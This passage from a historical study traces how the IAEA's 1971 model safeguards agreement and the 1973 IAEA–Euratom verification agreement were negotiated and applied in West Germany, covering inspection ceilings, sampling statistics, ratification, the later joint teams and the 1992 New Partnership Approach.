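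The state can also limit access further if it concludes that "unusual circumstances" require it. The state and the IAEA must then promptly find another way for the agency to do its work. The text does not define unusual circumstances, and the state decides whether they exist. An accident would presumably count, but a company might also hope to use the clause to keep a new process secret. The director general must report each arrangement to the Board, so a government that used the clause often would have to explain itself to other governments.

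### How many days

The old rules had limited the number of visits to smaller plants and given inspectors access at any time to larger ones. The new text limits the time inspectors spend on routine inspection, even at the largest plants. This time is measured in man-days. A man-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours, and a man-year is 300 man-days.

The ceiling depends on the type of plant and, for most plants, on E, the amount of nuclear material in effective kilograms. E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput. The formulas below come from the booklet that the IAEA issued in 1972.

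| Type of plant | Ceiling on routine inspection per year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any plant with E of 5 or less | One inspection | Small research reactor: one inspection |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 man-days | Large power reactor: 50 man-days |
| Other plant with plutonium, or with uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E man-days, but never less than 450 | 400 kg of plutonium: 600 man-days |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E man-days | 600 tonnes of uranium at 3% (E = 540): 316 man-days |

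For a plant that handles 400 kilograms of plutonium a year, E is 400 and its square root is 20, so the ceiling is 30 × 20, or 600 man-days. The IAEA could send two inspectors for 300 days each, or keep one inspector on duty around the clock, in three shifts, for 200 days.

The small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe was designed for 40 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would contain roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium. The formula gives about 424 man-days, so the minimum of 450 applies. That is enough to keep an inspector at the plant around the clock for 150 days.

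Keeping one inspector in a plant around the clock all year takes 1,095 man-days. The formula allows this only when the plant handles more than about 1,330 kilograms of plutonium a year. Kratzer was therefore right that the ceilings permitted continuous access to commercial reprocessing plants. At Rokkasho's full capacity of 6,600 kilograms, the ceiling would be about 2,440 man-days, enough to keep two inspectors there around the clock. Smaller plants, like those West Germany had in 1971, lost continuous access.

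Because of the square root, inspection also grows much more slowly than the plant. A plant with four times as much plutonium gets only twice as many man-days. At 400 kilograms a year, inspectors have one and a half man-days for each kilogram, and at 6,600 kilograms about a third of a man-day. This is partly reasonable, since a larger plant does not need proportionally more people to watch its cameras and read its gauges, but the IAEA also has to rely most on watching at large plants.

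The IAEA may pool the allowances of all plants of the same type in a country. In a state with ten large reactors, the agency has 500 man-days in total and can use more than 50 of them at one reactor. If the state thinks the agency is concentrating too much on particular plants, it can ask for consultations. The ceilings apply only to routine inspections, so checks on the first declaration, exports and imports, and suspicious events do not count towards them.

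The IAEA must keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, even when that is below the ceilings. The agreement lists reasons for inspecting less, such as the quality of the state's own accounts or close ties between its nuclear industry and those of other countries. The IAEA and a state can agree on a different maximum if the Board finds the change reasonable. Imai wondered whether more time for discussion would have produced different formulas.

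### The state's own accounts

Every state has to set up a national system to account for its nuclear material, based on the same kind of balance that the Karlsruhe scientists used. The system collects figures from the plants, and the IAEA verifies the system's findings. The IAEA has to make full use of the system and avoid unnecessarily duplicating its work.

Japan's rivalry with Euratom largely caused this. Japan would accept a special role for Euratom's inspectors only if it got equal treatment, so it built a national system and asked the IAEA to recognise it too. The United States refused to give Japan that status, but the committee then gave every state's accounts an official role, which narrowed the difference between Euratom's members and other countries. Ungerer welcomed this because it met a serious request from several states.

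Japan wanted stricter limits. According to Ozga, it proposed that states should establish that no nuclear material had been diverted, with the IAEA verifying the finding. It also wanted inspectors to watch the state's instruments and seals without being able to install their own. The committee did not adopt these proposals as they stood. Under the model agreement, the IAEA may make independent measurements, take duplicate samples and check the calibration of the operator's instruments. It may also use its own seals and install its own equipment, but only where the detailed arrangements with the state provide for it.

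The committee weakened the IAEA's basic task. In the director general's draft, the agency had the right and duty "to apply safeguards" in order to prevent diversion. Australia objected that only a state could prevent diversion. In the final text, the agency has the right and duty "to ensure that safeguards will be applied", for the exclusive purpose of verifying that nobody has diverted the material. The new wording left open whether the IAEA itself would apply all the safeguards, which was useful to Euratom.

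Johnson, a British safeguards specialist, wrote in 1977 that the result was little more than self-control, because it normally started from a declaration by the country under inspection. Kratzer defended the division of labour, arguing that the IAEA could not do the basic bookkeeping for every plant in the world and would have had to intrude further into the plants to do so. He stressed that a judgement about diversion still had to rest on independent evidence. Auditors work the same way, and the comparison supports Kratzer as long as the agency uses its right to take its own measurements. If the agency mostly reads the books, Johnson's case is stronger.

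### Special inspections

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection if the state's explanations and the routine inspections do not give it adequate information. It can also ask for one to check a special report. A state must send such a report without delay if it may have lost more material than an agreed limit, or if an unexpected gap in the plant's containment could have let someone remove material. A special inspection can exceed the yearly ceiling, go beyond the strategic points, or both.

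The agency must consult the state at once, before it sends inspectors, and it gets access to additional places "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, either side can take the dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators. If the Board decides that access is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to act without delay, even before the arbitrators rule. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, it can report the state to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly.

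The consultations gave a company with secrets time to cover equipment or propose another way of answering the inspectors' question, but a state with something to hide would get the same time. The power therefore depends heavily on the Board's willingness to act quickly against a government, including one of its own members.

The negotiators also left some doubt about whether inspectors could use special inspections to visit places that a state had never declared. The agreement covers "all" material in all peaceful activities, which suggests that they could. But the Italian governor, quoted by Ozga, could not conceive of the IAEA having to deal with material that a state had not put on its inventory. American representatives told an IAEA official that the agency did not need to search for secret plants because the United States would supply information when necessary.

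*INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) defends the broader reading, that inspectors' role also covered undeclared material. In the early 1980s, after Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq, American former inspectors said publicly that their role had been limited to declared material. The paper argues that this contradicts the text and that the Board confirmed the original meaning in 1992. The wording supports the broader reading, but routine inspections were limited to strategic points, declared accounts and a maximum number of days, so they would not have led an inspector to an undeclared plant. He would have needed information from elsewhere before he could ask for a special inspection.

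### A departure or an adaptation?

Lawrence Scheinman, an American political scientist who studied the IAEA, saw a sharp contrast between the 1971 rules and the agency's statute, which gave inspectors access at all times to all places. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a standard history of the treaty, called the new rules a dramatic departure from the older system. American disarmament experts were already uneasy in July 1970, when they told the *New York Times* that the inspector would become mainly an auditor, a much smaller role than the United States had planned for him after the war.

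The negotiators viewed the model agreement favorably. Ungerer called it a reasonable solution that left the IAEA able to do its job efficiently, and more than a political compromise. Kratzer argued that the main principles for protecting industry had long been part of the IAEA's system and that the committee had mostly restated them. Igor Morokhov, the Soviet governor, praised the text for protecting industrial and commercial interests, although West German politicians had accused his country of planning industrial espionage.

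Kratzer's argument holds for the general promises of secrecy and restraint, but Scheinman and Shaker were right about access. The old rules did not restrict inspectors to a fixed list of places in a plant or limit their yearly time in large plants. The IAEA lost less in practice than on paper, because it had used its old powers mainly at reactors and never in West Germany. Under the new text it would have fewer rights inside each plant, but its safeguards would cover every civil plant in the country that held a significant amount of nuclear material.

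West Germany had obtained nearly everything Ungerer's instructions asked for. He wrote that the text had largely dispelled the industrial states' fears, and that the remaining fears could disappear once the United States and Britain had their own civil plants under safeguards and the IAEA had shown how it would use its powers. But Bonn could not simply sign the model agreement and ratify the treaty, because Euratom's members had handed important powers over inspection to the European Community. The IAEA first had to negotiate with Euratom about who would do the inspecting.

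## What did the 1973 agreement settle, and did it meet Bonn's condition for ratifying?

The 1973 agreement left Euratom's inspectors to do most of the checking in seven countries. IAEA inspectors could watch part of that work and, where watching was not enough, take measurements of their own. Bonn had wanted the IAEA only to check Euratom's methods and reports. It didn't get that, but it got most of the protections it had requested for its companies. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 1975, five and a half years after signing it.

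### A mandate at a price

Under the Euratom treaty, a member state could not make a safeguards agreement with an outside organisation unless the European Commission took part. The five members without nuclear weapons therefore asked the Commission to negotiate with the IAEA for all of them. First they had to agree among themselves on what "verification" meant, which the negotiators of 1967 had left open.

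West German officials had written confidential principles in 1967 and 1968 under which the IAEA would check Euratom's controls but have no right to carry out inspections of its own. Bonn hoped to make this the common position of the Euratom states. After the Netherlands again threatened to go its own way, the partners instead adopted a Dutch and Belgian definition of the IAEA's role. Euratom would carry out the inspections. The IAEA would examine Euratom's methods and reports, and could occasionally send its own inspectors to observe Euratom's inspectors. Bonn had given up its strictest position before talks with the IAEA began.

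France had nuclear weapons, had not signed the treaty and would not be a party to the agreement. But it had a say over the mandate, and used it to obtain a resolution that Euratom would in future inspect plants in member states with nuclear weapons only if the government declared them open to inspection. According to the Bundestag's *Bericht und Antrag des Auswärtigen Ausschusses* (1974), a report by the West German parliament's foreign affairs committee, France still had to declare any plant that used material bought on condition of safeguards. About 85 per cent of its fissile material came from the United States on such terms, so Euratom would go on inspecting most French plants for the time being. The share would fall if France enriched its own uranium or bought more from the Soviet Union, which had not asked it for safeguards. Bonn did not expect French enrichment to make much difference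 before 1980.

In 1967 Euratom had appealed to Bonn partly because its inspectors also went into French civil plants. Bonn now had to accept that France could gradually close those plants to them. The resolution was also hard to reconcile with the Euratom side's own conditions for an agreement. The first condition listed in *Die internationale Kontrolle der europäischen Atomindustrie* was that Euratom's safeguards should continue without restriction in every member state. The Community's Council of Ministers approved the mandate on 20 September 1971.

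### Seven rounds of talks

The talks opened on 9 November 1971 at the Egmont Palace in Brussels. Helmut Sigrist, a German who ran Euratom's external relations at the Commission, led the Community's delegation. David Fischer, the IAEA's head of external relations (not Adrian Fisher, the American negotiator), led the agency's. Participants from both sides described the talks in interviews about fifteen years later.

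Sigrist began by announcing that the Community would do its own inspections through Euratom, and that the IAEA would have to be content with auditing Euratom's methods and accompanying its inspectors on occasional visits. Fischer rejected this just as sharply. He said the treaty had given the task to the IAEA, which was willing to cooperate with the Community in carrying it out.

Inspection was one of the few powers the Commission still had in nuclear affairs, and one participant recalled that it had defended this power "like lions". The IAEA's delegation had instructions to apply the model agreement, which it thought already took enough account of Euratom. It resisted every change to the text because other countries would ask for the same changes, and Japan was determined to claim any privilege that the Europeans won.

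At first Euratom's negotiators were unfamiliar with the model agreement, and the IAEA's negotiators did not see why the Community's institutions mattered so much to its members. The IAEA's delegation was more united, and it took the initiative by turning from questions of principle to practical proposals. Euratom's delegation had to clear each step with the member governments. A German participant remembered that this sometimes took more effort than the talks with the IAEA.

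Both sides needed the talks to succeed. If they ran past the treaty's eighteen-month limit, which fell in May 1973, Washington would have had to break either the treaty or its supply agreement with Euratom. American law would have obliged it to honour the treaty, so Western Europe could have lost its American uranium. *Die internationale Kontrolle der europäischen Atomindustrie* describes this as a hidden guillotine over Europe's nuclear industry. The danger had passed by the time the article appeared in 1973.

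The IAEA needed a deal to make the treaty credible, because without the Euratom countries the treaty would have covered mostly countries with little to inspect. By April 1973 the treaty was in force for 78 countries, and the agency had negotiated 40 other agreements under it. But according to Sigvard Eklund, the agency's director general, the countries in the Euratom agreement had more than half of all the nuclear power plants in states without nuclear weapons.

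Just before the negotiations ended, the two sides quarrelled over the title. Fischer wanted to call it a safeguards agreement, like all the others. Sigrist insisted on "verification agreement" because he thought the Community applied the safeguards and the IAEA only verified them. In Vienna, however, "verification" meant inspecting the plants themselves, as it had in earlier disarmament treaties. They settled on a neutral title, an agreement "in implementation of" two paragraphs of the treaty's third article.

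Bonn's word "verification" survived in the preamble, which notes that the states had called for "a verification agreement" when they signed the treaty. The West German government also kept using the word at home. Its bill for parliament, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 5. April 1973* (1973), adds *Verifikationsabkommen* in brackets after the official title. Boulanger, a government official, later told a nuclear industry audience that nobody except the Germans called it that, and that they no doubt knew the reasons.

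The negotiators had a complete text on 21 July 1972. The Council of Ministers approved it in September, and the IAEA's Board of Governors soon afterwards. After more argument over how to apply it, the parties signed in Brussels on 5 April 1973. Denmark and Ireland, which had joined the Community that January, signed too, and the new agreement was to replace their existing agreements with the IAEA.

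### Who does what

The Centre for International Law's *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973) reproduces the full text. Most of it repeats the model agreement, including the strategic points, yearly ceilings and secrecy rules, with Euratom in the place of the state. Under Article 3, which defines the relationship between the two organisations, the IAEA "shall apply its safeguards" so that it can verify Euratom's findings, and this verification includes "independent measurements and observations". Sigrist could point to the provision on verifying Euratom's findings as proof that those findings came first, while Fischer could point to the words "its safeguards", on which the IAEA had insisted so that nobody could say it only checked Euratom's work.

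A Protocol of 25 articles, with the same legal force as the agreement, divides the work between Euratom and the IAEA. Euratom first collects information on the plant's design from the operator, using a questionnaire that both organisations have agreed, and they examine it jointly. Euratom then sends the IAEA a complete proposal for the plant's facility attachment, including the inspection methods and an estimate of the days needed, and the two organisations work out the final version together. The model agreement had left some doubt about who chose the strategic points, but in the seven countries Euratom would write the first draft.

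The operators continue to report to Euratom. According to *Die internationale Kontrolle der europäischen Atomindustrie*, about 360 plants were under Euratom's safeguards in March 1971, and they sent in some 3,000 balances and stock lists a month. Sixty people ran the system. Under the Protocol, Euratom checks and analyses these reports, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA a monthly report of every change in stocks. The IAEA therefore gets its figures only after Euratom has processed them. To find a mistake made by an operator or by Euratom, the IAEA would have to compare the report with the plant's own books, which its inspectors may examine.

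IAEA inspectors visit only during Euratom's inspections, and attend only some of them. If they can achieve their purpose by watching Euratom's inspectors, they must do only that. They may do their own checks where the arrangements for the plant provide for it. They may also do so during a visit if they find it "essential and urgent", could not otherwise do their job, and could not have foreseen the need. To help the IAEA decide which inspections to attend, Euratom tells it beforehand how many items its inspectors will check and what those items contain. Afterwards, Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers from the inspections the IAEA attended and its reports on the rest.

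This division favoured the operators in two ways. The IAEA kept its right to make some inspections without notice, but the Protocol requires it to coordinate even these with Euratom, so they surprise the operator only if Euratom keeps them secret. The IAEA also cannot order more frequent stocktaking on its own, because the confidential arrangements fix how often the operator takes stock. If the IAEA thinks it needs more, it has to raise the matter in a liaison committee of the two organisations and get Euratom's agreement.

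The liaison committee meets at least once a year, and more often at a lower level to discuss individual plants. It reviews the estimates of inspection days and deals with complaints. It can make proposals but cannot impose a decision. Disputes not settled by negotiation go to five arbitrators, two from each side and a chairman whom those four elect.

The agreement also changed Euratom's task. Writers in Eastern Europe had argued that if Euratom did the inspecting, the Euratom treaty's exemption for defence material would leave West Germany a way to the bomb. Under the agreement, besides checking that material was used as declared, Euratom had to make sure that no material in civil use in the seven countries went into nuclear explosives. This gave its inspectors the same purpose as the IAEA's, at least outside France and Britain.

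Secrecy depended on Euratom too. Euratom decides whether to keep a sensitive design on its own premises instead of sending it to Vienna, and whether to declare that unusual circumstances require tighter limits on access. A West German company that wanted such protection had to persuade officials in Brussels or Luxembourg, some of whom came from countries with competing firms. But Euratom's inspectors already had access to the company's plants.

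### A thin layer of samples over a fatter one

The IAEA had to explain how it could reach its own conclusion with so little work. Fischer, in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, described a "thin" layer of IAEA samples on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. Euratom takes samples to test the operator's figures. The IAEA takes duplicates of some of those samples and analyses them itself, which tests both the operator and Euratom.

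Random checks are surprisingly powerful against large frauds. Suppose that a store holds 1,000 containers, each with a kilogram of plutonium according to the books, and that 100 of them really contain something worthless. A container chosen at random is genuine nine times out of ten. The chance that 22 of them are all genuine is 0.9 multiplied by itself 22 times, or about 10 per cent. In general, if a fraction f of the items is false and the inspector checks n of them,

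probability of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 10 per cent and n at 22, the result is 90 per cent. The size of the store hardly matters, so 22 checks would give about the same result among 10,000 containers.

Suppose Euratom samples 100 of the 1,000 containers and the IAEA takes duplicates from 22 of those. The IAEA's 22 represent the whole store, because a random choice from a random choice is still random. The agency therefore has its own 90 per cent chance of discovering the fraud, even if Euratom's laboratory is unreliable. The IAEA can also use the 22 samples to check Euratom's results. If Euratom had reported false results for ten of its 100 samples, the IAEA would have about a 93 per cent chance of catching at least one.

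The IAEA depends much more on Euratom to detect a smaller theft. If only ten containers were false, the missing ten kilograms would still be enough for a bomb. Euratom's 100 samples would include at least one of the ten about 65 per cent of the time, but the IAEA's 22 would do so only about 20 per cent of the time. To reach 90 per cent without Euratom's help, the agency would have to sample about 200 containers. These figures assume that checking a false container always exposes it, but some measurements would miss the loss if the thief had removed only a little from each container.

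Fischer attached two conditions. The IAEA had to be able to check both the operator's and Euratom's measurements, and the choice of samples had to be purely random. The second is the weak point of the method, because if somebody steered Euratom's inspectors towards the genuine containers, all the IAEA's duplicates would be genuine too. The Protocol therefore requires the two organisations to agree in advance on how to select samples at random and how to check the standards for calibrating instruments. In some cases, the IAEA can draw its own samples if the arrangements provide for it.

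Fischer justified the thin layer of IAEA inspections by pointing to Euratom's independence. Under the model agreement, the IAEA has to consider how independent a state's inspectors are of the plant operators when it decides how much to inspect. Euratom's inspectors worked for neither the operators nor the governments, so a government that wanted to hide a theft could not simply order them to look away. The West German government expected the IAEA to apply the same test to Japan. It told the foreign affairs committee that a purely national inspectorate would be less credible, so the agency would need more inspections there.

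### How much inspection the plants could expect

The two organisations work out in advance how many days their inspectors will need at each plant. These figures go into the confidential arrangements and are the maximum for that plant under normal conditions. This lower limit applies only as long as Euratom does its part, including sending its reports and carrying out its own inspections. If Euratom failed to, the Protocol leaves it to the liaison committee to sort out what happens next.

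The published agreement contains no percentages, and Fischer gives none either. The figures in circulation come from Gijssels, who published an account of the agreement in 1973. He put Euratom's inspections at 20 to 50 per cent of the model agreement's ceiling, depending on the type of plant, and the IAEA's at 6 to 15 per cent. IAEA inspectors would accompany Euratom's on roughly 20 to 35 per cent of their inspections. The calculations are in confidential documents, so nobody outside the two organisations could check these numbers against them.

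For a plant that handles 400 kilograms of plutonium a year, the ceiling is 600 man-days. By Gijssels's figures, Euratom would use 120 to 300 of them and the IAEA 36 to 90. The IAEA would have one inspector in the plant for three to seven and a half days a month, while about 33 kilograms of plutonium passed through. For the small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe, with a ceiling of 450 man-days, the ranges would be 90 to 225 for Euratom and 27 to 68 for the IAEA.

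These numbers overstate how much the IAEA gave up, because the model agreement already required it to stay below the ceilings where it could. They also overstate the burden on the plant. IAEA inspectors arrived together with Euratom's, which meant more visitors on the same days but few extra days of disruption. But with at most 90 man-days a year, the IAEA could not watch a plutonium plant continuously and would have to rely on Euratom, cameras and seals.

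### What Bonn had asked for and what it got

Bonn had made ratification conditional on an agreement that met its terms. The table compares West Germany's main demands from 1967 to 1969 with the 1973 agreement.

| Demand | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom goes on inspecting | Met in full | It keeps its system in all seven countries |
| Routine inspectors go only to strategic points | Met in full | Wider access requires a special inspection |
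| A limit on inspection time | Met in full | The agreed maximum is below the model agreement's ceiling |
| The IAEA only checks Euratom's checks | Met in part | It normally observes, but it can measure for itself |
| No double inspection | Met in part | The two inspectorates share visits and samples, but both enter the plants |
| A fair division of costs | Met in part | Each party pays its own, and the IAEA pays for extra samples it asks for |
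| American and British plants face inspection too | Promised | Neither country had an agreement with the IAEA yet |
| French and Soviet plants face it too | Not met | Neither country accepted IAEA inspection |

The last demand was the least realistic, and Bonn had stopped insisting on it in 1967. The agreement covers nuclear material but not exported equipment, which Bonn's statement had also addressed.

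The demand for verification is the hardest to judge. *Die internationale Kontrolle der europäischen Atomindustrie* concludes that the agreement fully deserved the name "verification agreement", because the IAEA only verified the results of Euratom's work. That is true of an ordinary visit, when the IAEA's inspectors mostly watch, but it understates their rights. They can test duplicate samples in their own laboratory, use their own instruments and, if Euratom's information is inadequate, ask for a special inspection. West Germany got much of what it wanted in practice, but the IAEA kept the legal position it had defended since 1967.

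Bonn did better on access than its negotiators could have expected in 1967, because the agreement also limited Euratom's inspectors. Ungerer noted in 1973 that when IAEA inspectors were present, Euratom's would no longer enter every part of a plant either. West Germany had helped write the strategic points into the IAEA's rules, and then got them into Euratom's rules over French resistance.

The foreign affairs committee asked whether the agreement prevented double inspection and industrial espionage. The government replied that the technical rules "largely" ruled out double inspection that would burden the plants, and that the IAEA had promised to protect business secrets. It conceded that the agency could send its own inspectors to some of Euratom's inspections and, in rare cases, carry out independent checks. The committee noted that Euratom's members could turn down any inspector, and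 it accepted the government's favourable view of the agreement.

The agreement was a reasonable answer to the fears of 1967. A Soviet inspector could enter a West German plant only if West Germany and Euratom had accepted him, he would normally be there with Euratom's staff, and he would see only the agreed points. The government also expected that some companies would have to alter their buildings to close off sensitive areas from IAEA inspectors. An inspector could still learn something from the plant's figures, but he had fewer opportunities to learn more than his job required. Secrecy depended on the IAEA's discipline, which nobody could test until the inspections began.

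Fair commercial competition looked less secure. On 3 October 1973 the German Atomic Forum, the industry's association, wrote to the parties in parliament that inspections would avoid distorting competition only if they applied equally to all industrial competitors, above all the United States. The government told the committee that Washington had been negotiating with the IAEA since May and would probably finish in the first half of 1974, though the American agreement did not take effect until 1980. Britain had put its civil plants under Euratom's safeguards when it joined the Community, and was also in talks with the IAEA. The Soviet Union was not yet competing on the world market. The committee decided that conditions were mostly, though not completely, fair. It regretted that France's special position had divided Euratom into privileged and unprivileged members.

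There was even less information about costs. The agreement makes each party pay for its own work, but West Germany contributed to the budgets of both inspectorates, and the government told the committee that it did not yet know in detail what verification would cost.

### Ratification

Bonn treated the treaty and the agreement as a package. On 10 September 1973, Chancellor Brandt sent parliament two consecutively numbered bills, one for the agreement and one for the treaty (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968*, 1973). Two weeks earlier, the Belgian government had put both into one bill (Chambre des Représentants, *Projet de loi portant approbation des actes internationaux suivants*, 1973).

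The foreign affairs committee discussed the agreement in five sittings and approved it unanimously in February 1974. Alois Mertes, a conservative critic of the treaty, was one of the four members who wrote the committee's report. The defence committee chose to give no opinion. The Bundestag then held a joint debate and final vote on the two bills, and approved both despite continued opposition to the treaty on the right.

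West Germany deposited its ratification on 2 May 1975, together with Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The first conference to review the treaty opened three days later. Japan ratified in June 1976.

Withholding ratification had worked best while the IAEA's members were writing the model agreement. It helped to win limits on inspection for every country, so Euratom's delegation had less left to demand when the talks opened in Brussels. Dependence on American uranium and Dutch threats to act alone also restricted how long West Germany could hold out for its remaining demands. When West Germany ratified, the agreement with the IAEA had still not taken effect because Euratom had yet to adapt its own rules, and Bonn could no longer use ratification to influence how the two organisations applied it.

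## Did the arrangement work once inspectors arrived?

IAEA inspectors first entered West German plants in March 1977, almost four years after the parties signed the agreement. Nobody has since shown that any of the seven countries diverted material from its civil plants to weapons. But Euratom and IAEA inspectors spent fifteen years repeating much of each other's work, and in 1991 it emerged that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors working under the same model agreement.

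### A late start

West Germany ratified the agreement in May 1975, but it could not take effect until Euratom replaced its older Regulations 7 and 8, which gave Euratom's inspectors more freedom inside a plant than the agreement gave the IAEA's. Küntzel describes long negotiations over the replacement, which changed procedures considerably for both the Commission and the companies. The new rules, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76*, are dated 19 October 1976 and took effect on 15 January 1977. The agreement took effect on 21 February 1977, according to *INFCIRC/193*, the IAEA's record of the text and its later changes.

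Some member states also had to pass laws before foreign inspectors could enter their plants, according to *History of the IAEA* by Fischer, who had led the agency's negotiators. Even counted from ratification, the treaty's eighteen-month limit ran out in early November 1976, so the Euratom states were nearly four months late.

The inspectors began work before all the paperwork was ready. Euratom and the IAEA did not settle the last disputes over the facility attachments for important plants until March 1979, so inspectors at those plants were not limited to strategic points at first.

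In the meantime Bonn got more of the equal treatment it had asked for in 1967. The British agreement with the IAEA took effect in August 1978, more than two years before the American one. France told its partners on 16 May 1975, two weeks after West Germany ratified, that it was willing to negotiate an agreement, according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1977)519* (1977). The French agreement took effect in 1981. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko offered to open some civil plants in June 1982, and the Soviet agreement took effect three years later. All four countries' offers were voluntary and partial, so their companies still faced a much lighter burden than West German ones.

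### Moscow and Washington reopen the terms

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Governments that exported nuclear technology then began to worry about reprocessing and enrichment plants, whose products can be used almost directly in a bomb. The IAEA and Euratom had worked out how to divide the work in 1971 and 1972, when it seemed enough for the IAEA to watch Euratom's inspectors most of the time.

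Soviet officials, increasingly suspicious of the long delay, asked the IAEA to reopen talks with Euratom. The American representative supported them, and Fischer had to go back to Brussels. Küntzel, citing a 1988 interview with Fischer, dates the Soviet demand to 1977 or 1978. It probably came in 1977, because the Community's Council of Ministers approved the main change that September.

Helmut Sigrist had opened the 1971 talks by insisting that the IAEA should only check Euratom's work. His British successor, Leonard Williams, accepted the core of the IAEA's proposal, that inspectors from both organisations should work as equals in joint teams at the sensitive plants.

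The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) describes how such a team worked. It was written for the agreement with Britain, but the Commission expected the same practical results in the seven countries. Joint teams would cover enrichment and reprocessing plants and any plant using significant quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Neither organisation's inspectors were in charge. Each side sent one inspector for tasks that needed two people, and either side could do tasks that needed one. The team drew up a single sampling plan and filled in common working papers, and each headquarters received identical copies of the data so it could reach its own conclusion. Requests to the plant's operator normally went through the Euratom inspector.

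In worked examples the Commission attached, Euratom would spend 670 man-days and the IAEA 630 at a plant reprocessing 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. At a factory turning 300 kilograms of plutonium a year into reactor fuel, Euratom would spend 530 and the IAEA 500. The model agreement's formula puts the IAEA's ceiling at about 950 man-days for the reprocessing plant and 520 for the factory. In 1973 Gijssels had expected the IAEA to use no more than 15 per cent of such ceilings, or about 140 and 80 man-days. At these plants the IAEA would now do nearly as much inspection as Euratom, although Fischer had described its inspection in 1973 as a thin layer.

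West Germany had therefore lost most of its protection against double inspection at the plants it had worried about most. In return, Euratom's inspectors also had to keep to the strategic points, because joint teams always included IAEA inspectors.

The Commission did not rewrite the inspection rules of 1971–72. By its own account nobody had ever reviewed them, and it feared that reopening them would upset the "delicate compromises" it had since reached with the IAEA. A West German law of January 1980 allowed an operator to refuse an IAEA inspector a particular check to protect confidential information. The two sides therefore had to argue the limits of access case by case.

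### The cost of having two inspectorates

Some of the West German companies that Bonn had set out to protect soon doubted that they needed Euratom. In December 1978 nuclear industry executives met politicians and policy analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations. Küntzel quotes the confidential minutes, which record one view that Euratom's controls, on top of the IAEA's, were "burdensome, costly and superfluous". The chairman, Karl Kaiser, defended Euratom for reasons unrelated to trade secrets. He answered that West Germany must not let it collapse, because it protected German interests abroad and kept the country from standing alone in international nuclear disputes.

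Relations between the inspectorates stayed poor. In 1985 the IAEA complained publicly of continuing "difficulties and disputes" with Euratom, and said the meetings of their liaison committee were to some extent a continuation of the 1971 negotiations. In the same year Fischer wrote that Euratom had put much of its effort into minimizing the IAEA's role, when it could have saved money by leaving most of the work to the IAEA. He suspected that France wanted Euratom to survive so that it could keep a close watch on West Germany. Fischer came from the IAEA's side, but Euratom's own officials later agreed with him about the waste. *How Euratom evaluates five years new partnership approach IAEA* (1997), written from Euratom's side, reports that a joint review in 1991 found a high level of duplication and far more inspection than in comparable countries elsewhere.

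*Safeguards in the European Union*, by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, two IAEA officials who were responsible for these inspections, describes duplicated work by the two inspectorates. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in the Euratom countries for laboratory analysis, and Euratom probably took at least as many, when about 300 between them would have been enough. Each organisation was also developing its own video surveillance system. Fuel factories took up 60 per cent of the two inspectorates' combined effort. At one German uranium fuel factory, where the IAEA was supposed only to observe Euratom, it spent 450 man-days a year. That was more than the model agreement's ceiling of 316 for a factory handling 600 tonnes of uranium at 3 per cent enrichment.

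On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach. It replaced the observation of Euratom's inspectors and the joint teams with a rule of "one job, one person", under which an inspector from either organisation could do a task for both, with spot checks on quality. The two would share laboratories, instruments and training, and use cameras and automatic measurement instead of inspectors where possible. Blix told his Board that the IAEA would not delegate its task and had to have all the information it needed to reach its own conclusions.

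The table shows the IAEA's effort, in man-days a year, before and after the change. Mixed-oxide fuel is reactor fuel made from plutonium and uranium.

| Plants | Around 1990 | After 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| A German uranium fuel factory | 450 | 65 |
| A mixed-oxide fuel factory | 650 | 330 |
| Another mixed-oxide fuel factory | 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 planned |
| All plants under the agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

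Part of the saving in inspection time came about because two large plants had shut down and the first of the mixed-oxide factories was not fully working. But the fall at the German uranium factory came mainly from cutting inspections that the IAEA's own standards did not require. The agency used the saved time elsewhere, including in the new states of the former Soviet Union.

*The role of regional systems in international non-proliferation safeguards*, a paper by European Commission officials in Luxembourg, concludes more broadly that about 80 per cent of the IAEA's safeguards resources in 1990 went to places where diversion was unlikely or out of the question. This argument served Euratom's interests because it supported lighter IAEA inspection in Europe, but events in 1991 made it hard to dismiss.

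As the European Union grew, new members joined the agreement, and the IAEA lists accessions from Greece to Croatia. It now covers 26 countries, every member state except France. Germany has fewer secrets for inspectors to see than it expected in 1967. The Karlsruhe reprocessing plant closed in 1990, the planned commercial one was never finished, and the last power reactors shut down in April 2023. The centrifuge plant at Gronau still enriches uranium under Euratom and IAEA inspection.

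### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty early, and its safeguards agreement took effect in February 1972. By 1990 its declared nuclear material included highly enriched uranium for a Soviet research reactor and 12.3 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which France had supplied for a larger reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. Inspectors visited twice a year and found nothing missing.

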